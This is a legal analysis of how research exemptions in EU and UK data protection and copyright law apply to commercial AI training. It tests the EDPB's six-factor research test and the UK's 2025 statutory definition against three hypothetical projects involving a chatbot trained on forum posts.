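# Research exemptions in data protection and copyright law, and their use for commercial AI development

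## What a research exemption does

A research exemption removes or relaxes legal duties when the purpose is research. Data protection law and copyright law both have such exemptions, and much research would be impractical without them. An epidemiologist cannot contact every former patient of a hospital for new permission, and a linguist counting words across a million newspaper articles cannot negotiate with every publisher. In the European Union, the exemptions also settle a conflict between rights, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both personal data and the freedom of science.

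AI companies now do something similar to the linguist's work on a far larger scale. They copy text and images, much of it personal or under copyright, and extract statistical patterns. If the law treats that as research, the companies have fewer obligations to the people whose material they use. How many fewer depends on the ordinary rules, so this section describes those first.

### The ordinary rules for personal data

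The main statute is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, including through an online identifier, so it will usually cover a forum post under a user name. Its duties fall on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to use the data.

A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six, including consent, a contract with the person, and a task in the public interest. Businesses that have none of these rely on legitimate interest, which allows use without consent unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh the controller's own.

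Even when a controller has a legal basis, the principle of purpose limitation bars it from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. To judge compatibility, it must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards it has. It also may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires.

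People also have the right to be told who is using their data, for what purpose and on what legal basis. They can demand erasure on several grounds, for instance if the controller no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. If the controller relies on legitimate interest or a public task, they can object, and it must then stop using the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override their interests. Article 9 bans the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless one of its exceptions applies. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

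### Which of these duties research softens

The GDPR has no single research clause. The relief sits in scattered provisions, most of which also serve public archives, historical research and statistics.

| GDPR provision | Ordinary duty | What research changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b) | Do not reuse data for an incompatible purpose | Reuse for research counts as compatible (the presumption of compatibility) | Safeguards under Article 89(1) |
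| Article 5(1)(e) | Do not keep identifiable data longer than the purpose requires | The controller may keep them longer | Only if it uses them solely for research, archiving or statistics |
| Article 9(2)(j) | Do not use sensitive data | Research can lift the ban | Only under an EU or national law with specific protections |
| Article 14(5)(b) | Notify people whose data came from elsewhere | Individual notice falls away if it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research | The controller must protect people in other ways, such as a public notice |
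| Article 17(3)(d) | Erase data on a valid request | The controller may refuse | Only if erasure would probably defeat or seriously impair the research |
| Article 21(6) | Stop when someone objects, unless compelling grounds override | The controller may refuse | Only if a task in the public interest makes the use necessary |
| Article 89(1) | General duties of security and data protection | Adds a duty to adopt safeguards, above all to use as little personal data as possible | Applies to all research use |

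Only some of these exemptions apply automatically. The presumption of compatibility applies as soon as the use counts as research, but a controller must justify each refusal of an erasure request or an objection. Researchers can rely on Article 9(2)(j) only once a legislature has passed an accompanying law. Article 89(2) likewise lets EU or national lawmakers limit the rights of access, correction, restriction and objection, so researchers' obligations may differ between member states. Where the same processing also serves another purpose, Article 89(4) confines those limits to the research part.

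Processing personal data for research always requires a legal basis under the GDPR. Recital 50, in the regulation's preamble, suggests that a controller needs no new legal basis when it reuses data for a compatible purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators, takes a stricter line. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft adopted in April for public consultation, treat compatibility and lawfulness as separate matters. A controller may often rely on its original basis, but it has to check that the basis suits the new use, and consent given for another purpose often will not. The EDPB also treats safeguards as a condition for every one of the research provisions. Its plain-language summary, *Scientific research* (2026), requires both a legal basis and safeguards.

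All of this is current law, but the European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The national governments settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations over the final text come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### Permission to copy

Anyone who wants to copy a work protected by copyright needs the rightholder's permission unless an exception applies. This rule applies to text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of works or data to find patterns, because a program normally has to copy a text before it can analyse it. Copyright law does not require permission to mine bare facts, because it does not protect them. A separate EU right protects databases against the extraction of their contents, and mining can infringe that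 right too.

*Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) created two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations (roughly, universities and non-profit or public-interest institutes) and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums. They may copy anything to which they have lawful access, including whatever is freely available online, to mine it for scientific research. Rightholders cannot opt out, and Article 7 makes any contract term that contradicts the exception unenforceable, but they may take proportionate steps to keep their servers secure.

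The copies may also stay in secure storage for later research, including checks on the results. Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar, notes in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* that empirical research generally needs data to remain available for corroboration.

Anyone may rely on Article 4 for any purpose, including a commercial one. The exception does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the work from mining in an appropriate manner, such as a machine-readable notice on a website. A contract can also exclude this kind of mining, because Article 4 is not among the exceptions that Article 7 protects from being overridden by contract. The miner may keep its copies only as long as the mining requires.

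In the recitals, lawmakers justified the generous terms of Article 3 by reasoning that an exception limited to bodies that carry out scientific research would do rightholders minimal harm. They also told member states not to provide compensation. This reasoning holds only as long as the exception is limited to those bodies. The lawmakers wrote Article 4 for businesses, which they expected to mine works for complex commercial decisions and new applications.

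### Who acts, what they do, and why

An exemption can depend on who acts, what they do, or why they do it, and the rules above combine these conditions in different ways. The GDPR's research provisions depend almost entirely on purpose. A pharmaceutical company and a university can both use them for almost any operation on personal data, provided the purpose is scientific research. Article 4 of the copyright directive depends only on what the user does. Article 3 imposes all three conditions, so a commercial laboratory that does exactly what a university does, for the same reason, still falls outside it.

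A condition on who does the research is the easiest to check, because an outsider can look at a body's statutes and owners. But it is crude and excludes good research by bodies that don't qualify. A condition on the purpose of the work is fairer but much easier to game, because the person claiming the exemption knows that purpose best. It also depends heavily on the meaning of "research", which is unsettled. Wyber (2026) observes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU instrument defines the term in its operative provisions. Under Recital 159 of the GDPR, it should be read broadly to include privately funded work, and the EDPB has proposed six factors for deciding doubtful cases under the GDPR.

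### Three test projects

Three invented projects make the differences concrete.

In the training project, a company runs an online discussion forum where 10 million people have written posts under user names over many years. When they joined, the company told them it would use their posts to run the forum. Some posts mention illnesses or political views, and many of the users left long ago. The company now trains a chatbot on the old posts, sells access to it, and publishes a technical report on how it built and tested the model.

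In the in-house safety study, the same company's staff check the finished chatbot for bias, meaning worse treatment of some groups of people. They use the forum posts to trace where any bias comes from, and the company publishes their methods.

In the outside audit, an auditor independent of the company asks the chatbot many questions, collects the answers and looks for harmful ones. The answers may contain personal data or passages from copyrighted works. Only some rules treat a university group doing the audit differently from a paid consultancy.

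The law does not reliably treat the audit as having the best claim to be research and the training project the weakest, though most people probably would. The in-house safety study resembles an example that the EDPB accepted as genuine research, in which a start-up studied bias in generative AI with a university, under ethical review, and published a peer-reviewed paper. But the company running the safety study has no university partner, and it has published methods, whereas the start-up published results. The EDPB refused research status to a retailer that analysed its sales data for marketing and shared the findings with nobody. The training project falls somewhere between the start-up and the retailer because it has both a product to sell and a report to show.

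### The training project with and without research status

Suppose first that training the chatbot does not count as research, and then that it does.

The company needs a legal basis either way. Its contract with users allowed it to hold their posts to run a forum, but does not cover building a chatbot, which the forum does not need. It cannot get consent from 10 million people, many of whom have left, so the remaining basis is legitimate interest. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) take a similar position on companies that scrape training data from other people's websites. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web EDPB guidelines on scraping for generative AI*, the draft makes legitimate interest the most likely basis and effectively rules out consent.

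The company must then show that the users' interests do not outweigh its own. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI making the impossible possible* lists measures that improve a scraper's chances, including filtering, opt-out tools, and steps that keep a model from memorising its training text. Research status shifts the balance in the company's favour without changing the legal basis. The EDPB allows a controller to give research significant weight, even if the motive is commercial.

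Research status has its largest effect on purpose limitation. Without it, the company has to assess whether selling a chatbot is compatible with running a forum. The two purposes are only loosely related. Users wrote to one another, some of them about their health, and a model might repeat what they wrote to strangers. Replacing user names with codes would help a little, though people often identify themselves in the text. The company could well fail this compatibility test, and a good argument on legitimate interest would not make up for that. If training is research, the test does not apply. The EDPB gives the example of an institute that collected social media posts to study a dialect and then used them to develop a spelling app, without a compatibility test. However, the app served another research project, and the institute was not selling it.

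Research status helps less with storage than it appears to. The company would like to keep the posts for the next version of its model. Without research status, it may keep them only as long as it needs them for a purpose it still has. Research status allows longer storage, but only if the company uses the posts solely for research, and a dataset that feeds a commercial product does not meet that condition. Even for pure research, the EDPB expects a controller to name at least a field of study and to review regularly whether it still needs the data.

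A forum may owe its users more notice than a rival that scraped their posts. Because the forum collected the posts from the users themselves, Article 13(3) requires it to tell them about the new purpose before training starts, and Article 13 has no exception for research. Article 14(5)(b) does, but only for data that came from elsewhere. The rival could argue that tracing 10 million people would take disproportionate effort, and the EDPB accepts large numbers, outdated contact details and data more than ten years old as reasons. It could try this argument without research status too, since the text gives research as the leading example and does not require it. The draft guidelines narrow the gap in practice. They accept public announcements where a researcher has no contact details and could find them only with disproportionate effort, but they warn controllers not to knowingly delete addresses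 when they expect to reuse the data. A forum with email addresses on file would have to write to its users.

Research status alone does not let the company use the posts about illness or politics. Without that status, the company needs explicit consent or must show that the users themselves manifestly made the information public. The EDPB interprets the second condition strictly, requiring that the user actively chose to publish. This will be hard to show for a forum where posts are public by default, and a post about a friend's illness does not count. With research status, the company may also rely on a national law under Article 9(2)(j), if one applies. The EDPB lists several such laws, including Section 27(1) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, but has not reviewed any of them. Whether research status helps therefore depends on the country and the wording of its statute.

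Suppose next that a former user asks the company to erase her posts. Without research status, the company must comply if one of the grounds for erasure applies, for example that it no longer needs the posts. With research status, it may refuse only if erasure would seriously impair the research. The EDPB reasons that losing one person's data may not seriously harm a project that uses data from very many people. The company could therefore rarely refuse to erase the posts of one user among 10 million.

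An erasure request is harder to deal with when it arrives after training. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the draft scraping guidelines acknowledge how difficult it is to make a model unlearn what it has learned. The company might argue that only retraining would satisfy the user and that retraining would wreck the project. But this argument is about cost and engineering and would apply equally to a model with no research purpose, so it is doubtful that Article 17(3)(d) was meant to cover it.

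Objections work in much the same way. An ordinary company must stop using the posts of a user who objects on grounds particular to her situation, unless it proves compelling reasons that override hers. A company with research status may refuse if it needs the posts for a task in the public interest. On the EDPB's reading, a private company can meet that condition without an official mandate if its legitimate interest coincides with a public one. But the posts must be strictly necessary to the task, and the number of people in the dataset is again a factor. A firm selling a chatbot would therefore have to show that its work serves a public interest and that it cannot do the work without this user's posts.

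Research status makes the company's obligations stricter only on safeguards. Any controller has to secure its data and assess the risks, but under Article 89(1) the company would also have to train on anonymised posts if it could. If it couldn't, it should replace names with codes wherever the research allows. The EDPB suggests further measures to fit the project, such as ethical review, an oversight board with representatives of the people concerned, an unconditional right to object, or a guarantee that the results will not be used to influence or affect the participants. A company that hopes to sell the chatbot to the same 10 million people could not give that guarantee, though a university studying old forum posts easily could.

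## When research counts as scientific under the GDPR

To use the GDPR's research provisions, a company has to show that its purpose is scientific research. The regulation does not define the term, so the argument usually starts from Recital 159, under which the term should be interpreted broadly. The recital's examples are technological development and demonstration, fundamental research, applied research, privately funded research, and public health studies in the public interest. It also refers to the EU's treaty objective of a European Research Area, which is partly about making industry more competitive.

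The GDPR has therefore never excluded research merely because it is commercial. Technological development is the most useful of these examples for an AI company, since building a chatbot is technological development in any ordinary sense. "Privately funded" helps less because it only describes who pays for the research.

The recital is of limited help to a company, though, because recitals guide the interpretation of the articles but create no rights. The EDPB also holds that the concept of scientific research, however broad, "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning". Its earlier guidelines on consent described research as a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. The disagreement is about how much a business must do to meet those standards.

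### Two narrower readings

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, made the first attempt at a stricter test. In a preliminary opinion, the EDPS (2020) worried that the line between research for the common good and research for private ends had blurred. Its examples included a 2014 study in which Facebook's data scientists tested whether emotions spread through the network. Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as informed consent. In the same year, the dating site OkCupid told badly matched pairs that they were exceptionally good for each other. The EDPS did not consider experiments like these scientific research under the GDPR.

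The EDPS proposed that the research provisions should apply when three criteria are met:

1. The project processes personal data.
2. The standards of method and ethics in the relevant field apply to it, including informed consent, accountability and oversight.
3. The researchers aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, "as opposed to serving primarily one or several private interests".

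The EDPS expressly accepted that profit-seeking companies can carry out scientific research, so the word "primarily" is very important. Hallinan, Boehm and Vettermann (2020), in *Comments on the EDPS' Preliminary Opinion on Scientific Research*, objected that the opinion excluded private research. This overstates what the EDPS wrote but reasonably predicts its effect. Most companies develop products mainly for their own benefit, so a test of whose interest the work mainly serves would exclude most of it.

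EU lawmakers went further two years later in the *Data Governance Act* (2022), which among other things governs the reuse of data held by public bodies. Under Recital 25, any research-related purpose qualifies, regardless of the institution's structure or finances, except research by a business "with the aim of developing, enhancing or optimising products or services". On that wording, the training project would clearly not qualify. The in-house safety study might not either, because finding bias in a chatbot is a way of improving it.

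It is doubtful that this exception carries over to the GDPR. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?* limits its conclusion to the context of that Act. Recital 25 is about the fees that public bodies may charge for reuse, and another recital of the same Act, on data that people donate for the general interest, repeats the GDPR's broad list of examples. An AI company could also argue that lawmakers excluded product development explicitly when they wanted to, and did not do so in the GDPR.

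Other EU laws give only limited guidance on what counts as scientific research. Wolters Kluwer points out that the AI Act exempts systems made solely for "scientific research and development", which could imply that research does not include development. The 2001 copyright directive refers to non-commercial scientific research, which implies that scientific research can also be commercial.

### The EDPB's six factors

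The EDPB set out the most detailed test, a list of six factors, in its draft guidelines of 15 April 2026. It based the factors on elements common to several existing descriptions of research, including a European code of conduct on research integrity and the Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook for measuring research and development.

If a project meets all six factors, the controller may presume that it is scientific research. If some are missing, the controller has to justify and demonstrate why the project still counts, and the case is stronger the more factors are present. The EDPB sets no minimum number and gives no factor more weight than another. This presumption is separate from the presumption of compatibility.

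The factors come with three worked examples: a pharmaceutical company testing a new drug for a rare disease on patients, the start-up's foundation-funded study of bias, and the retailer's sales analysis. The table matches the EDPB's reasons to the factors.

| Factor | What the EDPB looks for | Drug trial | Start-up | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Method | A systematic approach, with a hypothesis or, for exploratory work, a stated objective | Research plan under the rules of good clinical practice | Funder requires established scientific methods | Not discussed |
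| 2. Ethics | The ethical standards of the field | Ethics committee reviews the plan | University's ethics board reviews the project | No independent review |
| 3. Verifiability | Work open to criticism, and results that reach others | Publication in a scientific journal | Peer-reviewed paper | No verifiable results, and nothing shared |
| 4. Independence | Qualified researchers, free to choose questions and methods and to publish | Company hires qualified, vetted researchers | Researchers choose the method; university adds expertise | Marketing staff do the work |
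| 5. Aim | Growth of society's knowledge and wellbeing, possibly alongside profit | Knowledge of the disease and better lives for patients | Other researchers benefit from the paper | Only the company's commercial interests |
| 6. Merit | Potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways | New scientific knowledge expected | Not discussed | No apparent potential |

The EDPB's three examples give limited guidance. The EDPB refused research status to the retailer's analysis without considering whether it was methodical, which it may well have been. It accepted the start-up's project without explaining what the project would add to science. More importantly, the first two projects do well on nearly all the factors and the retailer's does well on none. No example shows a project that clearly meets some factors and clearly misses others, as much corporate AI work probably does.

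Preparing for a project can also count as scientific research. The EDPB includes extracting, filtering, curating and categorising data, provided that these steps have a clear scientific objective. It applies similar reasoning to databases that serve later research projects. An AI company that turns old forum posts into a clean dataset is therefore doing research only if the work that follows is also research.

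### The factors and the three test projects

All three projects should be able to satisfy the factor on method. The engineers on the training project will have compared mixtures of data and measured the results, and they can probably document this, although building a chatbot that people will pay for is an odd research objective. The in-house safety study has an obvious hypothesis, that certain kinds of post make the chatbot treat some groups worse. The auditor should decide on its questions and its definition of a harmful answer in advance. If it just talks to the chatbot until something goes wrong, it has to rely on the allowance for exploratory work.

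Ethical standards are a bigger obstacle for the company. According to the EDPB, these standards protect people who take part in research and include respect for human autonomy, consent to participate, transparency, accountability and oversight. The forum's users joined to talk to one another, and nobody asked them to take part in a study. The training project and the in-house safety study use the same posts, so both have this problem. An outside ethics board could review either project, as the university's board did for the start-up, but it would probably ask why the company did not consult the users. The outside audit hardly raises the issue, because the auditor questions the chatbot and comes across personal data only when an answer includes some.

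To satisfy the verifiability factor, researchers must expose their hypotheses, methods, data and conclusions to criticism, normally after peer review, and share their results now or later. They may hold some things back to protect trade secrets. The training project's technical report counts for something, but it counts for less if it gives test scores and hardly describes the training data, because outsiders then have little to check. The in-house safety study is weaker on this factor because the company has published its methods but not its findings, which it could easily publish too. A university group would normally publish its audit. A consultancy that sends a confidential report to one client has shared its results in a literal sense, but nobody else can criticise them.

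The EDPB accepts that researchers in commercial companies can be independent if they have academic qualifications or proven experience, or work under someone who does, and are free to define their questions, choose their methods and publish. The staff on the training project may be excellent scientists, but their managers presumably decide what to build and when to release it. The in-house safety study meets this factor only if the company would let its staff publish a finding that the chatbot is badly biased. The outside auditor has the strongest claim to independence, though a consultancy's claim could be weaker if its client sets the questions and controls publication.

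The training project's result is least certain on the factor concerning aim. The EDPB closely follows the first half of the EDPS's third criterion, the growth of society's knowledge and wellbeing. But it drops the contrast with private interests and states that researchers may also pursue commercial ones. The retailer failed because its aims were solely commercial. That leaves open the case of a company that mainly wants to make money but also adds some knowledge, which fairly describes the training project. The EDPS's 2020 test would probably have excluded the project, but the EDPB's draft may not.

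The other two projects meet the aim factor more easily. A less biased chatbot benefits its users as well as the company. The outside audit fits the factor well, even if someone pays for it. The EDPS argued in 2020 that democratic societies rely on independent researchers to investigate the role of big technology companies.

To judge merit, the EDPB would look at the goal stated in the project plan, and an expert committee might assess it. If the company trains its chatbot with known techniques on a new set of posts, it is hard to see how that contributes to science. A new training technique would have a stronger claim, and the phrase "apply existing knowledge in novel ways" is broad. The in-house safety study also has a better claim, because a method for tracing bias back to its source could help other developers. The outside audit is weaker on merit than on the other criteria. An auditor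 that runs a standard set of questions on one more chatbot learns a fact about one product, which is useful to the public but contributes little to science.

A university's audit therefore has the best prospects, and it could meet all six factors if it is somewhat novel. The company would probably have to argue that its in-house safety study qualifies, mainly because the findings are unpublished and the study's independence is in doubt. For the training project, it can point to its method, a report and perhaps some merit. It would have to justify the weaknesses on ethics, independence and aim without knowing how much each one counts.

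The auditor has the best claim to research status but needs it least, because the presumption of compatibility matters when someone reuses data, and the auditor collects the chatbot's answers for the audit itself. It can rely on legitimate interest. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), it has to show that its interest is lawful and clearly stated, that it really needs the data, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. An auditor that looks for harmful answers and deletes stray personal data should usually meet these conditions. Research status matters far more to the company, which wants to reuse 10 million people's posts.

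### The argument that training a model is research

A company could try to bypass this weighing of factors by arguing that training a model is itself research. On this argument, each training run is an experiment because nobody knows exactly how the model will turn out, and it produces new knowledge about how data and design affect a model's abilities. Recital 159 treats technological development as research and covers private funding, so a profit motive is no obstacle. Wyber reports that members of the European Parliament have proposed rival amendments, some to confirm that AI training can be research and others to exclude it.

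The argument is strongest if one reads Recital 159 on its own. *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data*, by the Brussels organisation Privacy Next, lists what the recital does not require, including publication, peer review, formal ethical approval, academic qualifications and institutional independence. If that list is decisive, most of the training project's weaknesses are irrelevant.

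But the claim about new knowledge needs care. Training produces a model that contains statistical patterns from the posts. Those patterns help the chatbot to answer questions, but nobody can read them, dispute them or build on them as they could with a linguist's finding about word use. A scientist would recognise knowledge about models, such as a result showing that one kind of data improves reasoning more than another. The company may well gain some knowledge of this kind, but it then has to show that it needed all 10 million people's posts to do so, because Article 89(1) requires researchers to use as little personal data as possible. If a much smaller experiment would have supported the same finding, the rest of the training served the product rather than the research.

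New knowledge is also not enough by itself. The retailer learned things about its customers that nobody had known before, but the EDPB still refused it research status. The company therefore needs something else to distinguish its work from the retailer's, which could be publication, the independence of its staff or its aim.

The company's best evidence seems to be publication, since it has a technical report and the retailer had nothing. Yet Facebook also published its study of emotions, and this did not persuade the EDPS. A company can write a report about almost anything it has built. Relying on publication could also exclude good scientific work, which sometimes stays secret for commercial reasons, as Privacy Next notes of drug development and AI. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a think tank within the law firm Hunton that more than 80 member companies help to fund.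 Its *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026) argues that companies already make their work verifiable in other ways, through patents, industry benchmarks and conference presentations. Outsiders can use a benchmark to compare two models, but they learn little from it about why one did better, and the explanation would be the scientific result.

The EDPB's own example helps the company on independence. In the drug trial, the manufacturer chose the drug, decided to look for side effects and hired the team, so the researchers were hardly free to define their question. The EDPB still credited them with independence because they were qualified and vetted. An AI company with well-qualified staff could claim independence on the same basis. However, the drug researchers also worked under an ethics committee and the rules of good clinical practice, and they were going to publish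 the results in a journal. The training project has no comparable constraints. CIPL argues for relaxing the independence factor because commercial model development is legitimately part of a company's product plans, but it concedes that the product often determines the research questions.

The drug trial is also the best comparison for the company's aim. The manufacturer must know whether the drug is safe in order to sell it, so its commercial and scientific aims coincide. The closest equivalent in AI is testing a model, or training small versions to compare methods. The run that produces the chatbot for sale looks more like manufacturing. The comparison is imperfect, because making another batch of pills produces no new knowledge, while a very large training run can reveal abilities that smaller ones did not. One possible test is whether the company would have used the same posts in the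 same way without a research question. For the final run, it almost certainly would have.

The argument therefore works quite well for experiments but badly for producing the model. The distinction can work in principle because the EDPB considers the purpose of the processing rather than the company as a whole. In practice, the company would have to decide in advance which runs are experiments and document them separately, and it would have a strong incentive to label everything an experiment.

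### Replies from industry and researchers

Industry mainly complains that the six factors narrow a concept that lawmakers deliberately made broad. CIPL welcomes the confirmation that commercial research can qualify, but objects that peer review, publication, independence and a contribution to wellbeing come from outside the GDPR. It cites a 2016 EU directive that defines research as systematic creative work to increase the stock of knowledge and devise new applications, with none of those conditions. It also expects that regulators will come to treat "indicative" factors as requirements.

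CIPL asks the EDPB to confirm that the allowance for exploratory projects covers iterative AI research, in which hypotheses change as the work develops. It wants "wellbeing" deleted, arguing that judging the social value of research is not a data protection authority's job. It also wants consent to participate removed from the factor on ethics, which it considers a principle mainly for clinical research. Finally, it asks for an example in which a company's own researchers satisfy the factors. This request seems fair, because the examples do not show how an ordinary corporate laboratory would fare. The start-up had a university partner, and the drug manufacturer hired its team for the trial.

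Privacy Next argues on constitutional grounds that the EDPB, whose task is to promote consistent application of the GDPR, has instead supplemented the law while the legislature was debating the same question. The organisation wants the EDPB to withdraw the guidelines until the Digital Omnibus negotiations end. The timing is awkward, but withdrawal would leave researchers with no guidance beyond Recital 159 until then.

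Academic researchers have their own objections. Sant, Bajada and colleagues (2026), in *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*, write from experience with brain imaging and research databases. FIZ Karlsruhe (2026), a German research information institute, reports that numerous researchers from several member states endorsed their reply. They fear that regulators will use the factors to decide which methods and fields are scientific enough, although the EU Charter and some national constitutions protect the freedom of science. Exploratory, qualitative and citizen-led projects can be legitimate science without peer review or formal qualifications, and the value of curiosity-driven work is often impossible to foresee.

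Sant and colleagues would prefer few substantive criteria or none. If there are indicators, they argue, research should not have to meet all of them, and regulators should interpret them by the standards of the relevant field. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, takes a related position on the proposed statutory definition, which it would base on the nature of the activity and its methods rather than on its expected contribution to innovation.

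Deferring to each field's standards works well where the field has strong standards of its own. Brain researchers, for example, answer to hospitals, ethics committees and funders. In machine learning, companies do much of the leading work and employ many of the leading researchers. The EDPS was already describing the movement of talent from universities to technology companies in 2020. If regulators adopted the AI field's standards, they would largely be adopting those of the companies whose claims they have to judge. An approach meant to protect academic freedom could then make it much easier for commercial AI training to qualify as scientific research.

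Other academics want the factors made firmer. The Guild (2026), an association of research universities, asks the EDPB to strengthen the factor on verifiability and to consider whether researchers have declared conflicts of interest. It also asks which factors are indispensable and whether strength on one can make up for the absence of another. Otherwise, it warns, one member state might accept three of the six factors while another requires four. The in-house safety study may be close to that threshold, so whether it counts as scientific research could depend on which national authority handles the case.

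### Whether the guidelines are final

The consultation closed on 25 June 2026, but the EDPB had not published a final version by early December. In the meantime, it finalised other guidelines, including those on legitimate interest. It adopted these on 10 November 2026, 25 months after publishing the draft in October 2024.

A similar delay would put the final research guidelines in 2028, though one precedent is a poor basis for a forecast. Lawmakers may well agree on their own definition before then. The Guild expects the guidelines to become outdated as soon as the Digital Omnibus passes, unless the EDPB takes the new definition into account. For now, a company that relies on research status has to plan around the draft, which is the best available guide to how regulators will reason. The EDPB can still change it, and a court could reject its reading in favor of the broad wording of Recital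 159.

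## The United Kingdom's test: research that can reasonably be described as scientific

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR as the "UK GDPR", so British companies faced the same uncertainty as European ones. Recital 159 called for a broad reading of scientific research, but the UEA Law School notes that the recital lacked legal force. Section 67 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now puts a definition into law, covering any "research that can reasonably be described as scientific", regardless of who pays for it or whether it is a commercial activity.

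The definition takes most of its examples from Recital 159. It is narrower than the recital because it includes technological development, demonstration, fundamental research and applied research only so far as they can reasonably be described as scientific. It is also broader, because the Act expressly covers commercial activity, whereas the recital mentioned only private funding. Public health studies count only if they are in the public interest. A company therefore has to show that its work is in the public interest if it studies how influenza spreads, but not if it builds a chatbot.

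The Act includes none of the EDPB's six factors and does not explain what makes research scientific, so the test depends almost entirely on the word "reasonably".

### The rules that depend on the definition

The four sections of the Act that matter most here cover consent, reuse, notice and safeguards. The sixth set of commencement regulations under the Act (2026) brought all four into force on 5 February 2026, together with the definition of scientific research.

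The rule on reuse is the most valuable one for an AI company. Section 71 adds Article 8A to the UK GDPR, which keeps the presumption that reusing personal data for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, as long as the controller has the required safeguards. The government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) state that, even when reuse is compatible, the controller cannot rely on a legal basis that does not fit the new purpose. The EDPB takes a similar view of the EU's GDPR in its draft guidelines, but British law now settles the point.

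The presumption does not cover data that the controller originally collected with people's consent. With a few exceptions, such as a public interest set out in legislation, the controller has to ask them again. Oddly, this gives controllers a reason not to rely on consent. A forum that relied on its users' consent must ask them again before it trains a model on their posts, but a forum that relied on its contract or on legitimate interest need not. A company that scrapes the same posts doesn't need the presumption, because it is collecting the data for the first time rather than reusing them.

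Section 68 lets researchers who cannot say at the start exactly what they will study ask for consent to an area of scientific research, subject to four conditions. Lord Vallance, a minister in the science department, told the House of Lords that people could withdraw this consent at any point and that researchers could not go beyond it (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*, a web copy of the official record). The section does not help the training project, because the company never asked its users for consent to research.

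The UK has removed a difference, still present in EU law, between the forum's duty to notify users and that of its scraping rival. A British forum that reuses its users' posts for research no longer has to inform each of them if that would take disproportionate effort, but it must make the information public. The disproportionate effort argument is weak if the forum still has working email addresses, since emailing 10 million people costs little. It is stronger for users who left years ago and whose addresses no longer work.

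The safeguards are now in a new chapter of the UK GDPR, *Safeguards for processing for research, archiving or statistical purposes*, which replaces Article 89. Its four articles work as follows:

- Article 84A lists the purposes that the chapter covers, including scientific research.
- Article 84B allows a controller to collect personal data for research and to anonymise them. Any other use is lawful only if the research cannot achieve its purpose without it, and every use needs appropriate safeguards.
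- Article 84C sets minimum safeguards. The research must not cause people substantial distress, for example, and only approved medical research may lead to decisions about particular individuals.
- Article 84D lets the government make further regulations on what counts as an adequate safeguard. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve them, and they cannot weaken the core of Article 84C.

Lord Clement-Jones, who spoke for the Liberal Democrats, objected that the power in Article 84D gave ministers wide discretion without meaningful scrutiny and could endanger the EU's decision to let personal data flow freely to the UK.

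Researchers who rely on the research exemption to use sensitive data, such as information about health or politics, must also show that their work is in the public interest. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets this broadly. Its guidance, which Viscount Colville of Culross quoted in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), includes "more efficient or more effective products and services for the public" as an example. But the ICO also warns researchers that pointing to their own private interests is not enough.

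### The dispute in Parliament

The government presented section 67 as a clarification, but Colville, a peer who belongs to no party, saw it as a loophole for AI companies. He supported AI research and praised AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but he feared "AI development camouflaged as scientific research". He noted that developers often describe work on a model's abilities, efficiency or even risks as science.

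He first raised the issue in committee on 10 December 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 10th Dec 2024*, 2024). His amendments would have limited the exemption to data reused solely for scientific research, extended the public interest condition to every field, and required an independent ethics committee. The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, replied that researchers often cannot tell in advance whether their work will benefit the public, and that ethics approval would slow down valuable projects. She also argued that "solely" was unnecessary because the existing rules already stopped a controller from using the research provisions for any other purpose.

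In January 2025, the Lords added the public interest condition anyway, but the House of Commons removed it. On 12 May, Colville proposed a different amendment, which the Lords also adopted. It defined scientific research as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and devise new applications, and it required researchers to follow "appropriate ethical, legal and professional frameworks, obligations and standards".

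Colville took the definition from the Frascati Manual, the OECD handbook that also influenced the EDPB's factors. CIPL has cited almost identical wording in Brussels as a more permissive alternative to those factors. This wording can look restrictive in the UK but permissive in the EU because the UK started from a much looser test.

Colville's best argument was about timing. Under the government's version, someone who suspects misuse has to complain to the ICO, which then decides whether the work was research. By his figures, the ICO was dealing with only 12% of data protection complaints within 90 days, against a target of 80%. By the time it ruled, the company would have trained its model, and removing the data would be very hard. A more precise definition would oblige developers to consider whether their work was research before they started. Colville was right that a company can apply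 a precise test in advance more easily than a vague one, but his amendment would not have made the ICO any faster, so a company willing to take the risk could still have trained its model before the ICO ruled.

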